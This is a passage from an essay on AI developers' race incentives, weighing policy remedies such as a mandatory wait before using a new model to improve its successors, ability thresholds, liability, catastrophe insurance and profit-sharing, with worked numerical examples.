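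A developer can defend continuing by arguing that a rival would take its place if it stopped. Kaplan defended Anthropic's new policy with a version of this argument. It is persuasive if the developer's staff and chips would go to a rival that is equally fast but less careful. It is weaker if few companies can compete at the frontier, because losing one might give the others more time. Every developer can also make the same argument, citing the others as its reason to continue.

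A developer can slow down without stopping altogether, by delaying one training run, as Anthropic did, or by offering to slow down if others do. This is easier for companies than for rival states, because the second company to build human-level AI may still earn a large income, while a state that fears domination sees coming second as a disaster.

### A speed rule for every developer

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would apply only to frontier developers. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model before it helps create its successor. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

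The rule would reduce the part of the incentive that comes from research feedback. In the earlier example, feedback increases a lead by 15% a month while copying erodes it by 10%, so the lead grows by 35% in six months. If a new model appeared every six months and the rule stopped feedback for the first three months, while rivals went on copying, the lead would instead shrink by 14% over the six months. The actual effect would be smaller, because the leader could still use its older models for research.

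However, the developer that finishes first would still be first to sell its model, because each rival would have to wait just as long after finishing its own. The rule therefore mostly preserves the ordinary commercial reward for finishing first. The rule also depends on someone outside the company checking which work counts as safety research, since the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.

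Another of Amodei's proposals would affect the commercial reward more directly by letting regulators block training or deployment of a model above certain ability thresholds if its safety had not kept up. A developer would then gain nothing by reaching a threshold early with inadequate safeguards. In the essay, he does not suggest where to set the thresholds, which would matter more than anything else in the rule. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which would remove the commercial reward for building it for any developer the law could reach.

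None of this binds developers in China. If American developers slowed down while Chinese ones didn't, the rule could reduce competition between Anthropic and OpenAI but increase pressure from abroad. Amodei would therefore combine the rule with limits on China's access to chips and foreign data centres.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. It lowers the expected reward for reaching human-level AI carelessly while barely changing the reward for reaching it safely. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Without this liability, a developer would have no legal reason to do more than the rules require.

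A developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it has $200 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $2 billion. A delay that cost $4 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer wouldn't delay.

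Insurance could change this. If the developer had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, an insurer that set premiums equal to the expected damage would charge $10 billion without the delay and $5 billion with it. The delay would cost the developer $4 billion but save it $5 billion in premiums. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

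*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions, pay for safety research and refuse cover. Trout thinks they could do much to reduce harm from frontier AI, because competition for market share, overconfident founders and limited assets lead developers to take too little care. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

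He doesn't expect a suitable market to appear by itself, so he proposes a law requiring developers to carry catastrophe insurance, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone. Under joint ownership, one company's recklessness could raise everyone's premiums, so each developer would have a financial reason to want careless rivals to slow down.

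Insurers are also unlikely to cover as much as the $1 trillion in the example, and they have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Liability and insurance therefore seem most useful for accidents that are very expensive but leave courts functioning and insurers able to pay.

### Sharing the winner's income

Profit-sharing would reduce the gap between the winner's income and the losers'. The windfall clause is the best-known version. Its effect on speed depends partly on who gets the money.

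In the earlier contest, three firms competed for $900 billion, the losers got nothing, and the firms spent $600 billion in total. If the winner has to give 40% of its income to the public, it keeps $540 billion and total spending falls to $360 billion. If the winner splits the same 40% between its two rivals instead, each of them gets $180 billion. Winning is then worth $360 billion more than losing, and total spending falls to $240 billion. Paying the rivals slows the race more, but it is harder to defend to the public, and a firm might enter the race just to collect a loser's share.

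Firms should find it easiest to agree to share the winner's gains when nobody knows who will win. Each firm then gives up part of an uncertain prize in return for some protection if it loses. Once one firm is far ahead, it has little reason to sign. A firm that signs alone also has less income to promise its investors, which could make it harder to pay for compute.

Sharing profits would have less effect on a developer that hurries because it fears China or thinks it would be the safest winner. But such a developer still needs investors, and they would be less willing to finance the race if the winner had to give away much of its income.
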